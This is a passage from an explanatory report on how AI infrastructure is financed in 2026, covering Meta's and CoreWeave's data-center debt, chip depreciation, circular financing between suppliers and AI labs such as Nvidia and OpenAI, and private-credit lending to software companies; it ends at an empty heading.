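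The accounting depends on who controls the venture. Meta leaves the venture's assets and debts out of its own accounts because it concluded that it lacked the power to make the most important decisions, which would be about finding new tenants or selling buildings. It also recorded no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment improbable. In March 2026, Meta's balance sheet showed only the value of its stake, $2.37 billion. According to Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026), Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, marked the decision as a key audit matter, a label for especially difficult judgments.

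Meta would therefore bear most of the loss if the campus lost its value early. Blue Owl's funds could lose their roughly $3 billion, and bondholders would lose money if Meta couldn't pay, if the guarantee's conditions didn't apply or if the threshold fell faster than the debt. The guarantee that protects bondholders also covers operations only until about 2045, while Meta could keep renewing its lease until about 2049.

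Meta repeated the arrangement in July 2026 for a data center in El Paso, Texas, with the asset manager BlackRock owning 80%. *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this kept most of the cost off Meta's balance sheet. The rating agencies S&P and Fitch rated the bonds A+ and AA−, respectively, largely because Meta again provided a guarantee.

Even so, the El Paso bonds, which mature in 2048, yielded about 7.5%. That was around half a percentage point more than the Louisiana bonds yielded on the same day, according to 李. On $12.55 billion of debt, half a point costs about $63 million a year. Both sets of bonds relied on the same guarantor, so the difference is probably because investors wanted a higher return to hold more debt tied to Meta.

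### Loans secured on chips

CoreWeave's notes fell below 80 cents on the dollar in October, but on October 22 a loan to one of its subsidiaries still traded at about 99 cents, as Burns reported. The subsidiary's lenders have first claim on specific chips and a specific customer's payments.

The subsidiary signed this $8.5 billion loan on March 30, 2026, with the Japanese bank MUFG as the lenders' agent, according to a filing by CoreWeave (2026). In a delayed draw loan like this one, the lenders commit the full amount at the start and the borrower takes it in stages as it buys equipment. The collateral is chips and a contract to use them. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reported that the customer was Meta and that its contracts were worth at least $19 billion.

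Banks and institutional investors lent CoreWeave the money, with Blackstone's credit and insurance arm as the anchor investor, according to Converge Digest, a trade publication. Just under half of the loan has a fixed interest rate of about 5.9%. The rest pays 2.25 percentage points over SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing in dollars. CoreWeave had paid 4 points over SOFR on a similar loan in July 2025. The new loan is due in March 2032.

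Moody's rated a CoreWeave loan A3, making it the first investment-grade loan secured on AI hardware and a customer contract, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that worked on the deal. CoreWeave's own bonds remain high-yield.

The subsidiary pays its lenders first and passes the rest to CoreWeave. The lenders can keep all the cash if CoreWeave goes bankrupt or breaches the customer contract badly enough for the customer to end it. CoreWeave has guaranteed most of its chip loans but not this one, so the lenders depend on Meta's payments and the value of the chips.

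CoreWeave's own money absorbs losses before the lenders' does. In an earlier loan, lenders advanced 90% against one class of customer contract and 75% against another. Cape Fear Advisors cited reports that the first customer was Microsoft and the second OpenAI, which suggests that lenders wanted more protection in case an AI lab failed. If a contract goes wrong, CoreWeave's shareholders lose first. Holders of its unsecured notes come next, because they can claim only what remains after the subsidiaries' lenders are repaid.

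Lenders are most vulnerable to late delivery of computing capacity. CoreWeave describes 98% of its revenue as "take-or-pay", meaning customers must pay for computing power whether or not they use it. But they owe nothing for capacity that CoreWeave hasn't made available. OpenAI can cancel an order if events outside CoreWeave's control delay it by 30 days, and can reclaim any unused prepaid fees. Meta's contract has a similar refund clause, but CoreWeave redacted the length of the delay in its filing. CoreWeave has disclosed no refunds or cancellations under these clauses and stated that it was meeting its loan conditions.

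A dispute over another data center suggests how lenders might react to a delay. In September 2026 Oracle sent the developer of a campus in New Mexico a notice seeking to defer its payments if the site wasn't ready in 2028. Cape Fear Advisors cited a *Financial Times* report that traders quoted the $18 billion of loans tied to the campus at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. Oracle said such notices did not in themselves mean a project was late.

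Chip loans are also reaching more investors. CoreWeave's next loan, for $3.1 billion, was the first of its kind that banks sold through the public loan market, where buyers can trade it afterward, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). A traded loan has a visible price, so outsiders can see trouble earlier. But funds that already hold hyperscalers' bonds can also buy these loans and take on more of the same risk.

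Meta's promises now support a large part of this debt. They back the Louisiana and El Paso bonds, CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan, CleanSpark's data center and a further loan of about $4.5 billion that CoreWeave was preparing in late November. An investor could hold debt from all five borrowers and still depend mostly on Meta.

### How fast chips lose value

A lender that seizes five-year-old AI chips may find that newer ones do the same work for much less, whereas a warehouse can be expected to stay useful for decades. The Bank of England reported in July that most long-term AI debt had paid for buildings and other facilities rather than chips. But JP Morgan estimated that AI chips could need over $2 trillion of funding in the next five years, so how long chips last may soon matter to many more lenders.

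A lender's risk depends on whether the borrower repays the loan faster than the collateral loses value. Suppose a borrower takes out an $800 million loan against $1 billion of chips and repays it evenly over five years. After two years, it still owes $480 million. If the chips lose their value evenly over six years, they are then worth $667 million, and the lender can recover the full balance by selling them if the borrower defaults. If the chips last only three years, they are worth $333 million, and the lender loses $147 million in a default.

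In 2026 there was evidence that chips have short useful lives and evidence that they have long ones. Customers were short of computing power and still wanted older chips, which suggests that chips can earn money for longer. CoreWeave charged more than $40 million per megawatt a year on short contracts in the third quarter, compared with $20 million to $25 million on contracts of four or five years, according to Cape Fear Advisors. High prices for immediate use confirm the shortage, but they are weak evidence of what the same chips will earn in 2031. Long contracts may be priced lower partly because computing power is expected to get cheaper.

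Rapid innovation is the main reason to expect chips to have shorter useful lives. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so a data center with a limited power supply may replace chips that still function because new ones would earn more.

Companies choose the lifespan they use to depreciate equipment in their accounts. Meta charged $4.38 billion of depreciation on servers and network equipment in the first quarter of 2026. The equipment had cost about $102 billion on average over the quarter, which implies a life of roughly six years. The estimate is crude, because the total includes network gear and may include old machines that Meta has already written off. If the true life were three years, the charge would double and reduce quarterly profit before tax by about $4.4 billion. Meta's net income that quarter was $26.8 billion, so the reduction would hurt its shareholders without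 threatening its lenders. A company that had borrowed most of the cost of its chips would be much less able to absorb such an error.

Lenders can avoid much of this mismatch by demanding repayment within a few years. CoreWeave's loans fall due after five or six years, and SpaceX finishes paying for its chips in five. The mismatch is harder to avoid for buildings. CoreWeave's main customer contracts last four or five years, but it rents many of its sites for 12 to 15 years. If a customer leaves after five years, CoreWeave still owes its landlords up to a decade of rent, and the landlords may owe their own lenders for even longer.

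### What the $4 trillion counts

In its November estimate, the Bank of England put the combined debts and promises of the five usual hyperscalers and SpaceX at just over $4 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), the total includes debt already issued, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and promises of backup funding. Such promises are called off-balance-sheet commitments when a company must honor them later but doesn't record them as debt today.

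These promises can be much larger than a company's ordinary borrowing. At the end of March 2026, Meta had $58.75 billion of bonds. It had also signed $182.9 billion of leases that had not yet begun, and had $237.7 billion of other commitments it couldn't cancel, mostly for cloud computing, servers and data centers. Together, the leases and other commitments were about seven times the size of its bonds. Meta added about $24 billion of contracts in April.

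The $4 trillion is not a forecast of losses, and most of it would never become a loss even in a bad year. A hyperscaler that pays rent gets a building to use in return, and one that pays for chips gets the chips. It loses only to the extent that they turn out to be worth less than it paid. Some of the promises will also cost nothing unless something goes wrong. For a guarantee, the expected loss is

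expected loss = probability of having to pay × average payment if it happens

In the $10 billion example, the guarantor could have to pay at most $7 billion. If there is a 10% chance that the tenant leaves and the site sells for $4 billion, and the guarantor otherwise pays nothing, its expected loss is $300 million.

Meta's worst case for Louisiana shows the same gap. Meta put its maximum loss at $46.0 billion, on a project with development costs of $27 billion. The $46.0 billion includes about $12.3 billion of rent for a campus Meta intends to use and the full $28 billion guarantee, which Meta would owe only if it left and the buildings were worthless. The rest is Meta's stake and the money it still has to contribute.

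The $4 trillion may also count some computing power twice. If one hyperscaler rents cloud capacity from another, the customer's purchase commitment and the provider's leases and chip orders may cover the same equipment.

The figure understates the risk in other ways. It omits the debts of smaller operators such as CoreWeave, unless a hyperscaler has guaranteed them. It also treats a short lease as a small commitment, although the building's lenders still need decades of rent to be repaid. When a hyperscaler exercises a right to leave, its obligations shrink and the landlord or the landlord's lenders bear the loss. Some suppliers have also invested in the AI labs that buy from them, so if a lab breaks a contract, they can lose both the sales and some of the value of their investment.

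Commitments can cause trouble even if they never produce a loss, because they fix spending in advance. The contracts Meta couldn't cancel in March 2026 required it to pay $42.3 billion during the rest of that year and $47.7 billion in 2027. If demand for AI disappointed, Meta could still cut spending on anything it hadn't yet ordered. That would first hurt its future suppliers and the lenders who had financed their expansion.

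## What happens when AI companies finance their own customers?

Some of the companies that sell computing power and chips to AI labs also help the labs pay for them, in return for a commitment to buy. This is the circular financing that the ECB warned about. Car makers also lend customers money to buy their cars, but most car buyers repay the loan from wages that don't depend on the car maker. An AI lab that spends more than it earns can pay its suppliers only while investors keep funding it, and some of those investors are the suppliers.

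### A $10 billion example

Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI lab, and the lab spends all the money on chips from the chip maker. At a gross margin of 70%, those chips cost $3 billion to make.

| | Chip maker | AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | pays $10 billion, gets it back and spends $3 billion making chips | receives $10 billion and pays it back |
| New asset | shares recorded at $10 billion | chips recorded at $10 billion |
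| Sales | $10 billion | none |
| Effect on first-year profit | $7 billion gain | $2 billion loss, if it spreads the cost over five years |

The chip maker has $3 billion less cash but reports $7 billion of gross profit. In effect, it has swapped chips that cost $3 billion to make for shares that it values at $10 billion. If the two companies had merged first, the combined group would have recorded no sale or profit, only equipment that cost $3 billion. Accounting rules generally let separate companies book the whole sale if the chip maker paid a fair price for the shares. Any overpayment would count as a discount on the chips and reduce the chip maker's revenue.

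The deal can add far more than $10 billion to the chip maker's market value. The company might keep about $5.5 billion in profit after tax. If investors expect a sale like this every year and value the company at 25 times its profits, they would pay almost $140 billion more for it. Index funds would then pass that gain, and any later loss, on to savers.

When a chip maker gives an AI lab the money to buy its chips, the sale is weak evidence that anyone outside the deal wants them. A customer who spends its own money shows that it values the product, but here the money came from the seller. Suppose the chip maker sells $30 billion of chips to unconnected customers in each of two years, and another $10 billion to the lab in the second year. Its reported revenue grows by a third, although the sales it didn't finance haven't grown.

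Real cases are harder to interpret. A lab might raise $10 billion from its chip supplier and $20 billion from pension funds, and earn another $10 billion from its users. Nobody can tell which dollars bought the chips. The lab may also use the chips to serve customers who pay with their own money, which would justify the supplier's confidence. Outsiders can learn more from how much the lab earns from users and how much of its spending those earnings would cover if investors stopped contributing.

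### What the supplier loses if the lab fails

Suppose the lab collapses a year later, after ordering another $10 billion of chips. The chip maker writes off its $10 billion of shares in the lab and loses an order that would have brought in $7 billion of gross profit. It may also be left with unsold chips that it made for the lab, and its new chips may have to compete with used ones sold by the lab's creditors.

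Over the two years, the chip maker has lost only the $3 billion it spent making the chips for the first deal. Its reported results look much worse because a $7 billion gain in one year is followed by a $10 billion loss in the next. Shareholders who bought shares expecting sales to grow would probably react more to the lost orders than to the $3 billion. If the lab had also borrowed to buy chips, its lenders would lose money too.

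When an AI company finances its own customer, its investment and its sales both depend on that customer, so it can lose both at once. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk", according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026). A pool of data-center loans that all depend on one tenant is exposed in a similar way.

### The IMF's 14 deals

In October 2026, IMF officials Vamvakidis and Wu reported in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* on 14 transactions since 2023 in which AI companies financed their own customers. These combined about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt with $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments, or about 68 cents of finance for every dollar of promised revenue.

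Stan reported that hyperscalers were the leading investors and that the companies receiving the money were financially weaker. A few recipients had received most of the financing and made most of the commitments. They also owed about $320 billion of the debt. Others must owe the remaining $330 billion, presumably investors or separate companies set up for the projects, so a lab's own balance sheet would show only part of what lenders could lose if it failed.

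The IMF counted only deals that companies had disclosed, so the true total is probably higher. But companies may not have paid out all the money they announced, and they can renegotiate their promises. The $1.4 trillion would also be paid over years, so it can't be compared directly with a single year's sales.

Vamvakidis and Wu described how stress at a company that receives the money could spread to its suppliers. It would lower their revenue forecasts and the value of their stakes in the company, which would weaken the debt behind the deals. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, the IMF's managing director, Georgieva (2026), named disappointing earnings at AI developers as one possible trigger and an unsettling incident involving a frontier model as another. Such an incident could damage confidence even if the labs' sales were growing. In a severe case, she expected losses to spread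 around the world because investors in many countries hold AI assets.

The IMF became more worried during 2026. In its April *Global Financial Stability Report*, it said that some AI companies relied increasingly on circular financing but that the effect on financial stability "appears modest currently". By October it ranked an AI correction among the three main risks to markets and thought circular deals could worsen it. In November, Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, put circular financing at over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt (Wilkins, 2026, *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy*). That is close to the October total of $950 billion, 68% of it debt, so it may not reflect many new deals. These figures measure how much money depends on the same companies, not how likely those companies are to fail.

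### Nvidia, OpenAI and a campus in Ohio

A data center project in Pike County, Ohio, ties Nvidia to OpenAI in several ways. Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, according to *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy* (Landymore, 2026). In August 2026 Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, which will build, own and run the data center campus. SB Energy is a subsidiary of SoftBank, a Japanese investment group and one of OpenAI's largest shareholders.

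OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a US data centre. Nvidia is backing the first phase, which covers 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity, and in return became that phase's exclusive chip supplier. Nvidia also has an option on another 3.75 gigawatts. For comparison, San Francisco used just over 5 gigawatts of electricity in 2024, according to eNCA's *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data centre in US, backed by Nvidia* (2026). The first 800 megawatts should be ready by 2028, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026).

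Nvidia also promised up to $105 billion to protect the value of the buildings, its largest such guarantee. Landymore described this as money provided toward the data center, but Nvidia pays only if things go wrong. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, set out the terms from Nvidia's securities filing:

1. OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent.
2. SB Energy tries to find another tenant at the same price.
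3. If it can't, it tries to sell the site.
4. Nvidia covers the remaining shortfall, up to $105 billion in total.
5. OpenAI owes Nvidia whatever Nvidia has paid.

Suppose OpenAI fails and Nvidia has to pay $25 billion. Nvidia then has a claim on OpenAI for that amount. If OpenAI is insolvent and its creditors recover 20 cents on the dollar, Nvidia gets back $5 billion, for a net cost of $20 billion. OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia is worth most if OpenAI misses a payment and later recovers, and much less in a bankruptcy.

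Nvidia would also lose most or all of its $30 billion stake, some of the value of its stake in SB Energy, and future orders from OpenAI. Meta's guarantee in Louisiana covers a campus that Meta itself will rent, so Meta can avoid paying out on the guarantee by staying, whereas Nvidia has no such control over whether OpenAI pays its rent.

The final terms were milder than early reports suggested. In July, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg reported that Nvidia was considering $250 billion in support, and its shares fell 5%. The signed agreement has a lower limit and, as Dina emphasized, covers the value of the buildings rather than OpenAI's rent. Because Nvidia guarantees completed data centers, its exposure should grow gradually as SB Energy finishes them.

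### What two labs have promised to pay

李 reports in *英伟达掷15亿美元入股SB Energy ，锁定8GW AI算力，OpenAI将成为唯一租户* that OpenAI had committed to use about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing by 2030. Expanding the Ohio campus could raise this to about 16 gigawatts, and Nvidia expected the 16 gigawatts to bring in about $600 billion of revenue by 2030. At that rate of $37.5 billion per gigawatt, the 12 gigawatts already committed would cost about $450 billion, excluding what OpenAI pays for buildings, electricity or other suppliers' chips.

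OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in a year to about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It therefore spent about $2.10 for every dollar it earned. Its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). OpenAI, however, said it was growing rapidly. At $50 billion a year, paying for the Nvidia computing alone would take nine years of revenue.

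Anthropic's commitments are larger. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) reports that a securities filing of November 2 disclosed about $895 billion of future spending, mostly for computing and infrastructure, compared with third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate and nearly two-thirds of the $1.4 trillion that the IMF counted, although the two totals may not cover the same contracts.

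| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Future commitments | about $895 billion | about $450 billion for Nvidia computing alone (estimate from Nvidia's figures) |

OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently. Reports in September put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion, but sources later said this figure had been raised to include sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Comparing the companies' unadjusted figures therefore understates OpenAI's revenue relative to Anthropic's.

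Whether Anthropic can pay depends on how fast it grows and when the payments fall due. If it paid the $895 billion evenly over ten years, it would pay about $90 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue comes to $68 billion a year, which wouldn't cover the payments even if it had no other expenses. But revenue in that quarter was 12 times higher than a year before and about 47% higher than in the previous quarter. One more quarter of growth at that quarterly rate would bring revenue to $100 billion a year.

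That growth rate was already falling, from about 144% the quarter before. Anthropic also made an operating loss after an operating profit in the second quarter, and blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. The $81.3 billion it raised in its IPO would cover less than one year of payments in this example. Commitments of this size also make it more expensive for a lab to delay a model on safety grounds.

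If either lab grew more slowly than planned, its suppliers might first renegotiate their contracts with it, since a supplier often recovers more from a smaller contract than from a bankrupt customer. The suppliers would still have to lower their forecasts. Hyperscalers are borrowing to build for customers like these, so the labs' revenue also matters to the hyperscalers' bondholders, including those who have never lent to a lab.

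### Lucent, Nortel and the telecom boom

Telephone equipment makers financed their customers in a similar way around 2000. After the US opened local phone markets to competition in 1996, many new carriers raised money to build networks before they had many subscribers. Lucent and Nortel, two of the largest equipment makers, competed for orders by offering to lend carriers the purchase price, a practice called vendor finance. By 2000 Lucent had promised customers about $8 billion of credit, roughly a quarter of its annual sales, and Nortel had promised about $3 billion.

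One of Lucent's borrowers was Winstar, a carrier that connected office buildings by radio. In 1998, Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion for equipment and services. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, after Lucent refused to advance more money. By then investors had stopped funding new carriers, so many of the financed customers failed within a short period. Lucent was also short of cash and had negotiated new bank credit earlier that year.

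The lost sales hurt Lucent far more than the unpaid loans did. Its annual revenue fell from about $38 billion in 1999 to about $8.5 billion in 2003, partly because it spun off some businesses. Nortel's revenue fell by roughly two-thirds between 2000 and 2002. Established phone companies, which had mostly paid with their own money, cut their orders too. An AI correction could likewise hurt chip makers badly even if they never financed a customer, because hyperscalers that pay for their own chips would buy fewer.

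The demand looks stronger this time. Many carriers built networks for internet traffic that took years to arrive, whereas in 2026 customers were paying extra for computing power they could use immediately. Anthropic's $17 billion in a quarter is also far more than the new carriers ever earned. The weakness in both cases is that the financed customers depend on the same investors staying willing to fund them. In 2001, investors stopped funding good and bad carriers at the same time.

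### The case for these deals

In a blog post reported by eNCA, Nvidia defended the Ohio deal by comparing it to its ordinary supply chain management and wrote that "OpenAI will pay the lease." Companies like Nvidia already reserve factory capacity and memory chips years ahead. Mitchell (2026) noted in *NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike* that power and land have become scarce as well. A site that opens in 2028 needs a commitment in 2026. According to 李, Nvidia regards land, power and buildings as the next strategic resource after chips, packaging, memory and networking. The same site can house several generations of chips, so its value doesn't depend on any one product.

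Nvidia also argued that some labs' need for computing has grown faster than their balance sheets and credit histories can support. A young company with fast-growing sales may deserve a loan that a cautious bank would refuse, and a supplier that knows the industry may judge the company better than the bank can. But the guarantee is worth something to lenders only because they doubt that OpenAI will pay for 20 years. Nvidia has taken on that risk, and it isn't a neutral judge of it because it profits from the chips that the guarantee helps it sell.

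A supplier may also have strategic reasons to finance its customers. Exclusive rights to a campus keep rival chip makers out, and shares in a lab are a hedge in case the labs, rather than their suppliers, earn most of the profits from AI. The shares offer no protection if the whole industry disappoints.

Full order books are weaker evidence of demand when suppliers finance their customers. Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns* noted that the IMF distinguishes "core" AI companies from others, and supposed that the core includes suppliers such as Nvidia and memory makers, which have sold most of their output years ahead. But suppliers have financed some of the customers placing those orders, so the orders are partly a result of the deals they are supposed to justify. Revenue from the labs' own users is better evidence, and it has grown very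 quickly.

The strongest reason not to worry is that the largest suppliers can absorb large losses. 李 reported that Nvidia expected each generation of chips at the Ohio campus to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. At the 70% gross margin in the earlier example, even the lower figure would produce $105 billion of gross profit, equal to the limit of the guarantee. Nvidia would earn that profit only if OpenAI or another tenant kept buying, but Nvidia has many other customers. Any loss would fall on its shareholders.

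That reassurance applies to equity bought with cash flow, but the IMF found more than twice as much debt as equity in the deals it reviewed. A hyperscaler that borrows to invest in a lab must repay its bondholders whether or not the lab survives.

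## Why are private loans to software companies exposed to AI?

Lenders to software companies can lose money if businesses buy a lot of AI, because those businesses may then stop paying for conventional software. Lenders to data centers have the opposite exposure and lose money if businesses buy too little AI. By the end of 2025, private credit funds had lent over $500 billion to companies that sell software by subscription, up from almost $8 billion in 2015, according to *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026), a short study by BIS economists.

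### Why lenders liked software

Subscription customers tend to renew, so a lender can predict a software company's income better than a shop's or a builder's. *AI disruption in private credit* (Avalos, Cornelli and Eren, 2026) counts software among the most reliable cash-flow businesses of the past decade, with high margins and little need for buildings or machines. But a company with few buildings or machines has little that a bank can seize. According to *Financing the digital economy* (Doerr, 2026), private credit helped pay for the shift to digital business after 2020 by lending against cash flows and intangible assets such as code and customer contracts.

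Many of the borrowers came to private lenders through private equity firms. These firms buy a company partly with their investors' money and partly with a loan that the company itself must repay, then try to sell it at a profit some years later. Tony Yoseloff, the chief investment officer of the hedge fund Davidson Kempner, said in November 2026 that about a third of US private credit loans in the past few years had gone into software, following private equity investment, according to 金融界's *“AI颠覆一切”撞上再融资压力! 多家对冲基金警告* (2026).

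Lenders usually set the size of a buyout loan as a multiple of the company's yearly profit. Many software companies made little profit because they were spending heavily to win customers, so some lenders used recurring revenue instead. For example, a company with $100 million of yearly subscription revenue and $70 million of costs could borrow $180 million from a lender who advances six times profit. A lender who advances 2.5 times revenue would lend it $250 million, which is more than eight times profit. The larger loan is safe only if the revenue lasts long enough for profit to grow enough to support the debt.

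Suppose a private equity firm buys this company for $800 million, using the $250 million loan and $550 million of its own money. The loan-to-value ratio is 31%, so the company could lose more than two-thirds of its value before a sale would not raise enough to repay the lender. At 9% interest, the company pays $22.5 million a year out of its $30 million profit.

### How much of private credit is software?

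Estimates of software's share range from about 15% to more than 50%, mostly because they measure different things. The most detailed data come from business development companies (BDCs), US funds that typically lend to small and mid-sized companies and must report every loan to the securities regulator each quarter. About 170 BDCs held about $550 billion of assets at the end of 2025. Avalos and colleagues found that $115 billion of this was lent to software companies.

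| Estimate | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| over 15% | BDCs' loans to subscription-software companies, 2025 | *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* |
| 19% | all direct loans to subscription-software companies, end of 2025 | *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* |
| about 21% | BDCs' loans to all software companies, end of 2025 | Avalos and colleagues |
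| about a third | US private credit loans made in the past few years | Yoseloff, in 金融界 |
| possibly over 50% | software loans compared with investors' own money, in funds that borrow | IMF, April 2026 |

Yoseloff's figure is higher than the BIS figures because it covers recent lending, when software was most popular, rather than all outstanding loans. The IMF's figure is higher because of leverage. If investors put $100 into a fund and it borrows another $150, it can lend $250. If 20% of that goes to software companies, the fund has $50 of software loans, equal to half of its investors' money. If those loans lost a fifth of their value, the investors would lose 10% of their money.

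The share of about a fifth is better established than the dollar total. If $500 billion is 19% of direct loans, all direct loans come to about $2.6 trillion, but the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026) put them at about $2 trillion. A fifth may understate the exposure to AI, since Avalos and colleagues noted that generative AI might also hurt business services, the only sector that borrows more from BDCs than technology does.

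### How AI can turn a safe loan into a bad one

A customer can use AI coding tools to build its own version of a program, or have an AI agent do the work it bought the program for. Rivals can also develop similar products more cheaply, which forces the borrower to cut its prices. About three-quarters of BDCs' software lending went to makers of general tools for productivity, automation and similar tasks, where AI can most directly replace the product.

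Suppose the company in the example loses a fifth of its revenue and manages to cut its costs to $62 million. Its profit falls from $30 million to $18 million, which no longer covers the interest. Its resale value falls much further, because buyers also pay less per dollar of revenue when they expect revenue to shrink. If they now pay three times revenue instead of eight, the company's value falls by 70%, from $800 million to $240 million, which is less than the loan.

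The company may survive until the loan is due, but it will then need a new loan to repay the old one. A lender who again advances 31% of the company's value would offer only $75 million. The private equity firm could put in the rest, but it has little reason to rescue a company in which its stake is worth nothing.

Fear of AI can cause the same failure before AI has taken any customers. If revenue stayed at $100 million but new lenders demanded 13% interest, the company would owe $32.5 million a year in interest, more than its whole profit. Yields on software loans rose from around 9% early in 2026 to above 13% by late November, according to EconoTimes' *Software Loan Yields Rise Above 13% as $65 Billion Maturity Wall Nears*. About $65 billion of software debt falls due in 2028 and 2029, and roughly $45 billion of it is rated B− or lower, deep in speculative grade. These yields are for leveraged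 loans, which have visible prices because investors trade them. Private credit funds lend to similar companies, so their borrowers probably face similar doubts.

Borrowers can postpone interest payments through payment in kind, which adds the interest to the debt. If the company did this for three years at 9%, it would owe $324 million instead of $250 million. Other borrowers have persuaded lenders to change the terms of their loans and extend them. The Bank of England cautioned in July that such measures may not be available to every borrower or last long. The measures also keep default figures low while the debts grow.

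### The sell-off of early 2026

Software companies' shares fell by almost 30% between October 2025 and February 2026, as investors began to doubt that subscription businesses would survive better AI tools. Shares in BDCs, the only part of private credit that many investors can trade daily, fell by about 10% on average. BDCs with large software holdings did around 5 percentage points worse than those with small ones, according to the BIS study. BDCs' shares also fell further below the funds' own valuations of their loans, which suggests that investors distrusted them.

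Avalos and colleagues found less evidence of alarm among investors. Listed BDCs with high and low software exposure traded at similar prices relative to their dividends. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Avalos and colleagues used data up to the end of 2025, before the worst of the sell-off, and grouped the funds by their exposure to software companies in 2020.

They also found that in late 2025 lenders charged software companies about the same credit spread as other borrowers, and that under 1% of software loans were behind on payments, a smaller share than for other loans. Lenders may have chosen only software companies as sound as their other borrowers, or competition for business during a long boom may have made lenders careless. Yields jumped during 2026, which suggests that lenders had charged too little for the risk, although it doesn't show that the borrowers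 were bad.

A fall in share prices doesn't necessarily hurt lenders. If the company in the example lost 30% of its value, it would still be worth $560 million, more than twice its loan. The sell-off was bad news for the private equity firms that own software companies, but for lenders it was mainly a sign that their protection against losses was shrinking.

Any losses would also overlap across lenders. About 60% of BDCs' software lending goes to companies that borrow from seven or more BDCs, up from under 10% in 2015. An investor who spreads money over several funds may therefore own parts of the same loans. The five largest lenders hold around 37% of the total.

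### Withdrawals and their limits

Before 2020, most BDCs were closed-end funds, according to EconoFact. Investors who wanted to leave early had to sell their shares to someone else at the market price. Many newer funds are semi-liquid, meaning investors can ask the fund each quarter to buy back their shares at its own valuation, usually up to 5% of the fund across all investors. US semi-liquid direct lending funds grew from $63.6 billion in 2022 to over $209 billion in 2025, according to *Semi-liquid structures* (Gilmore, 2026). Their investors are often wealthy individuals.

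The cap protects the fund but can also encourage investors to withdraw. If investors ask for 15% of the fund and it pays out 5%, each of them gets a third of what they requested. An investor who wants $10,000 therefore has a reason to ask for $30,000, and one who doesn't need money yet has a reason to request it early.

By April 2026, Blue Owl, Ares, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR had all limited withdrawals from private credit funds, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*. Other managers paid out more than the 5% cap. The IMF observed that some funds had kept to the cap although they apparently had the money to pay more, which left investors unsure what to expect next time. Investors withdrew $12.7 billion from nontraded business development companies (BDCs), the main type of semi-liquid private credit fund in the US, in the first half of the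 year, according to Kelly (2026), *After a tough year, are private credit funds and BDCs in line*.

Fang, Goldstein and Zeng (2026) found in *The Fragility of Semi-Liquid Private Credit Funds* that the funds' cash and the repayments due on their loans were not enough to pay out 5% every quarter. New money also dried up as withdrawals rose, so funds sold loans, borrowed more or paid late. Each of these responses leaves the remaining investors worse off, which gives them a reason to leave too. Suppose a fund has $100 from investors and $80 of debt, and borrows to pay out 5% of investors' money each quarter. After a year it has $81 of investors' money and $99 of debt, so its debt has risen from 0.8 to 1.2 times its investors' money, even though it has made no new loans.

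Fang and colleagues also found that inflated valuations made the outflows worse. If a fund values its shares at $100 when they are worth $92, investors who leave at $100 gain at the expense of those who stay. The loss to those who stay builds up slowly. If investors withdrew 5% each quarter for a year, the remaining shares would be worth about $90 instead of $92. An investor might well accept a 2% loss, so overvaluation probably matters most when people expect the true value to keep falling.

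The IMF concluded in April that the danger to the financial system was limited, because most private credit investors can't withdraw on demand. It estimated that semi-liquid funds, which allow limited withdrawals, held about $300 billion, or 15% of direct lending. Even if all of them paid out the maximum 5% each quarter for a year, investors would receive about $56 billion, less than 3% of the $2 trillion market. In the IMF's stress test of a few large funds, they had enough cash to meet 5% withdrawals for 9 to 11 quarters under mild stress and 5 to 7 under moderate stress. The cash would run out sooner if managers allowed withdrawals above 5% or if borrowers drew on credit lines the funds had promised them.

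Fang and colleagues' findings are compatible with this view. The researchers showed that caps don't prevent a run on a fund, but they didn't show that such a run would damage the rest of finance. In May, the ECB likewise judged that private credit alone was unlikely to cause systemic instability at the time. It was more worried that insurers and pension funds could lose money if trouble spread to leveraged loans, high-yield bonds and shares.

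The IMF's argument applies better to existing loans than to new lending. Semi-liquid funds more than tripled in three years, so they were an important source of new money for private credit. If savers stop contributing, the funds will have less to lend when software companies need to refinance in 2027 and 2028, even if the funds aren't forced to sell assets.

### Where things stood in late 2026

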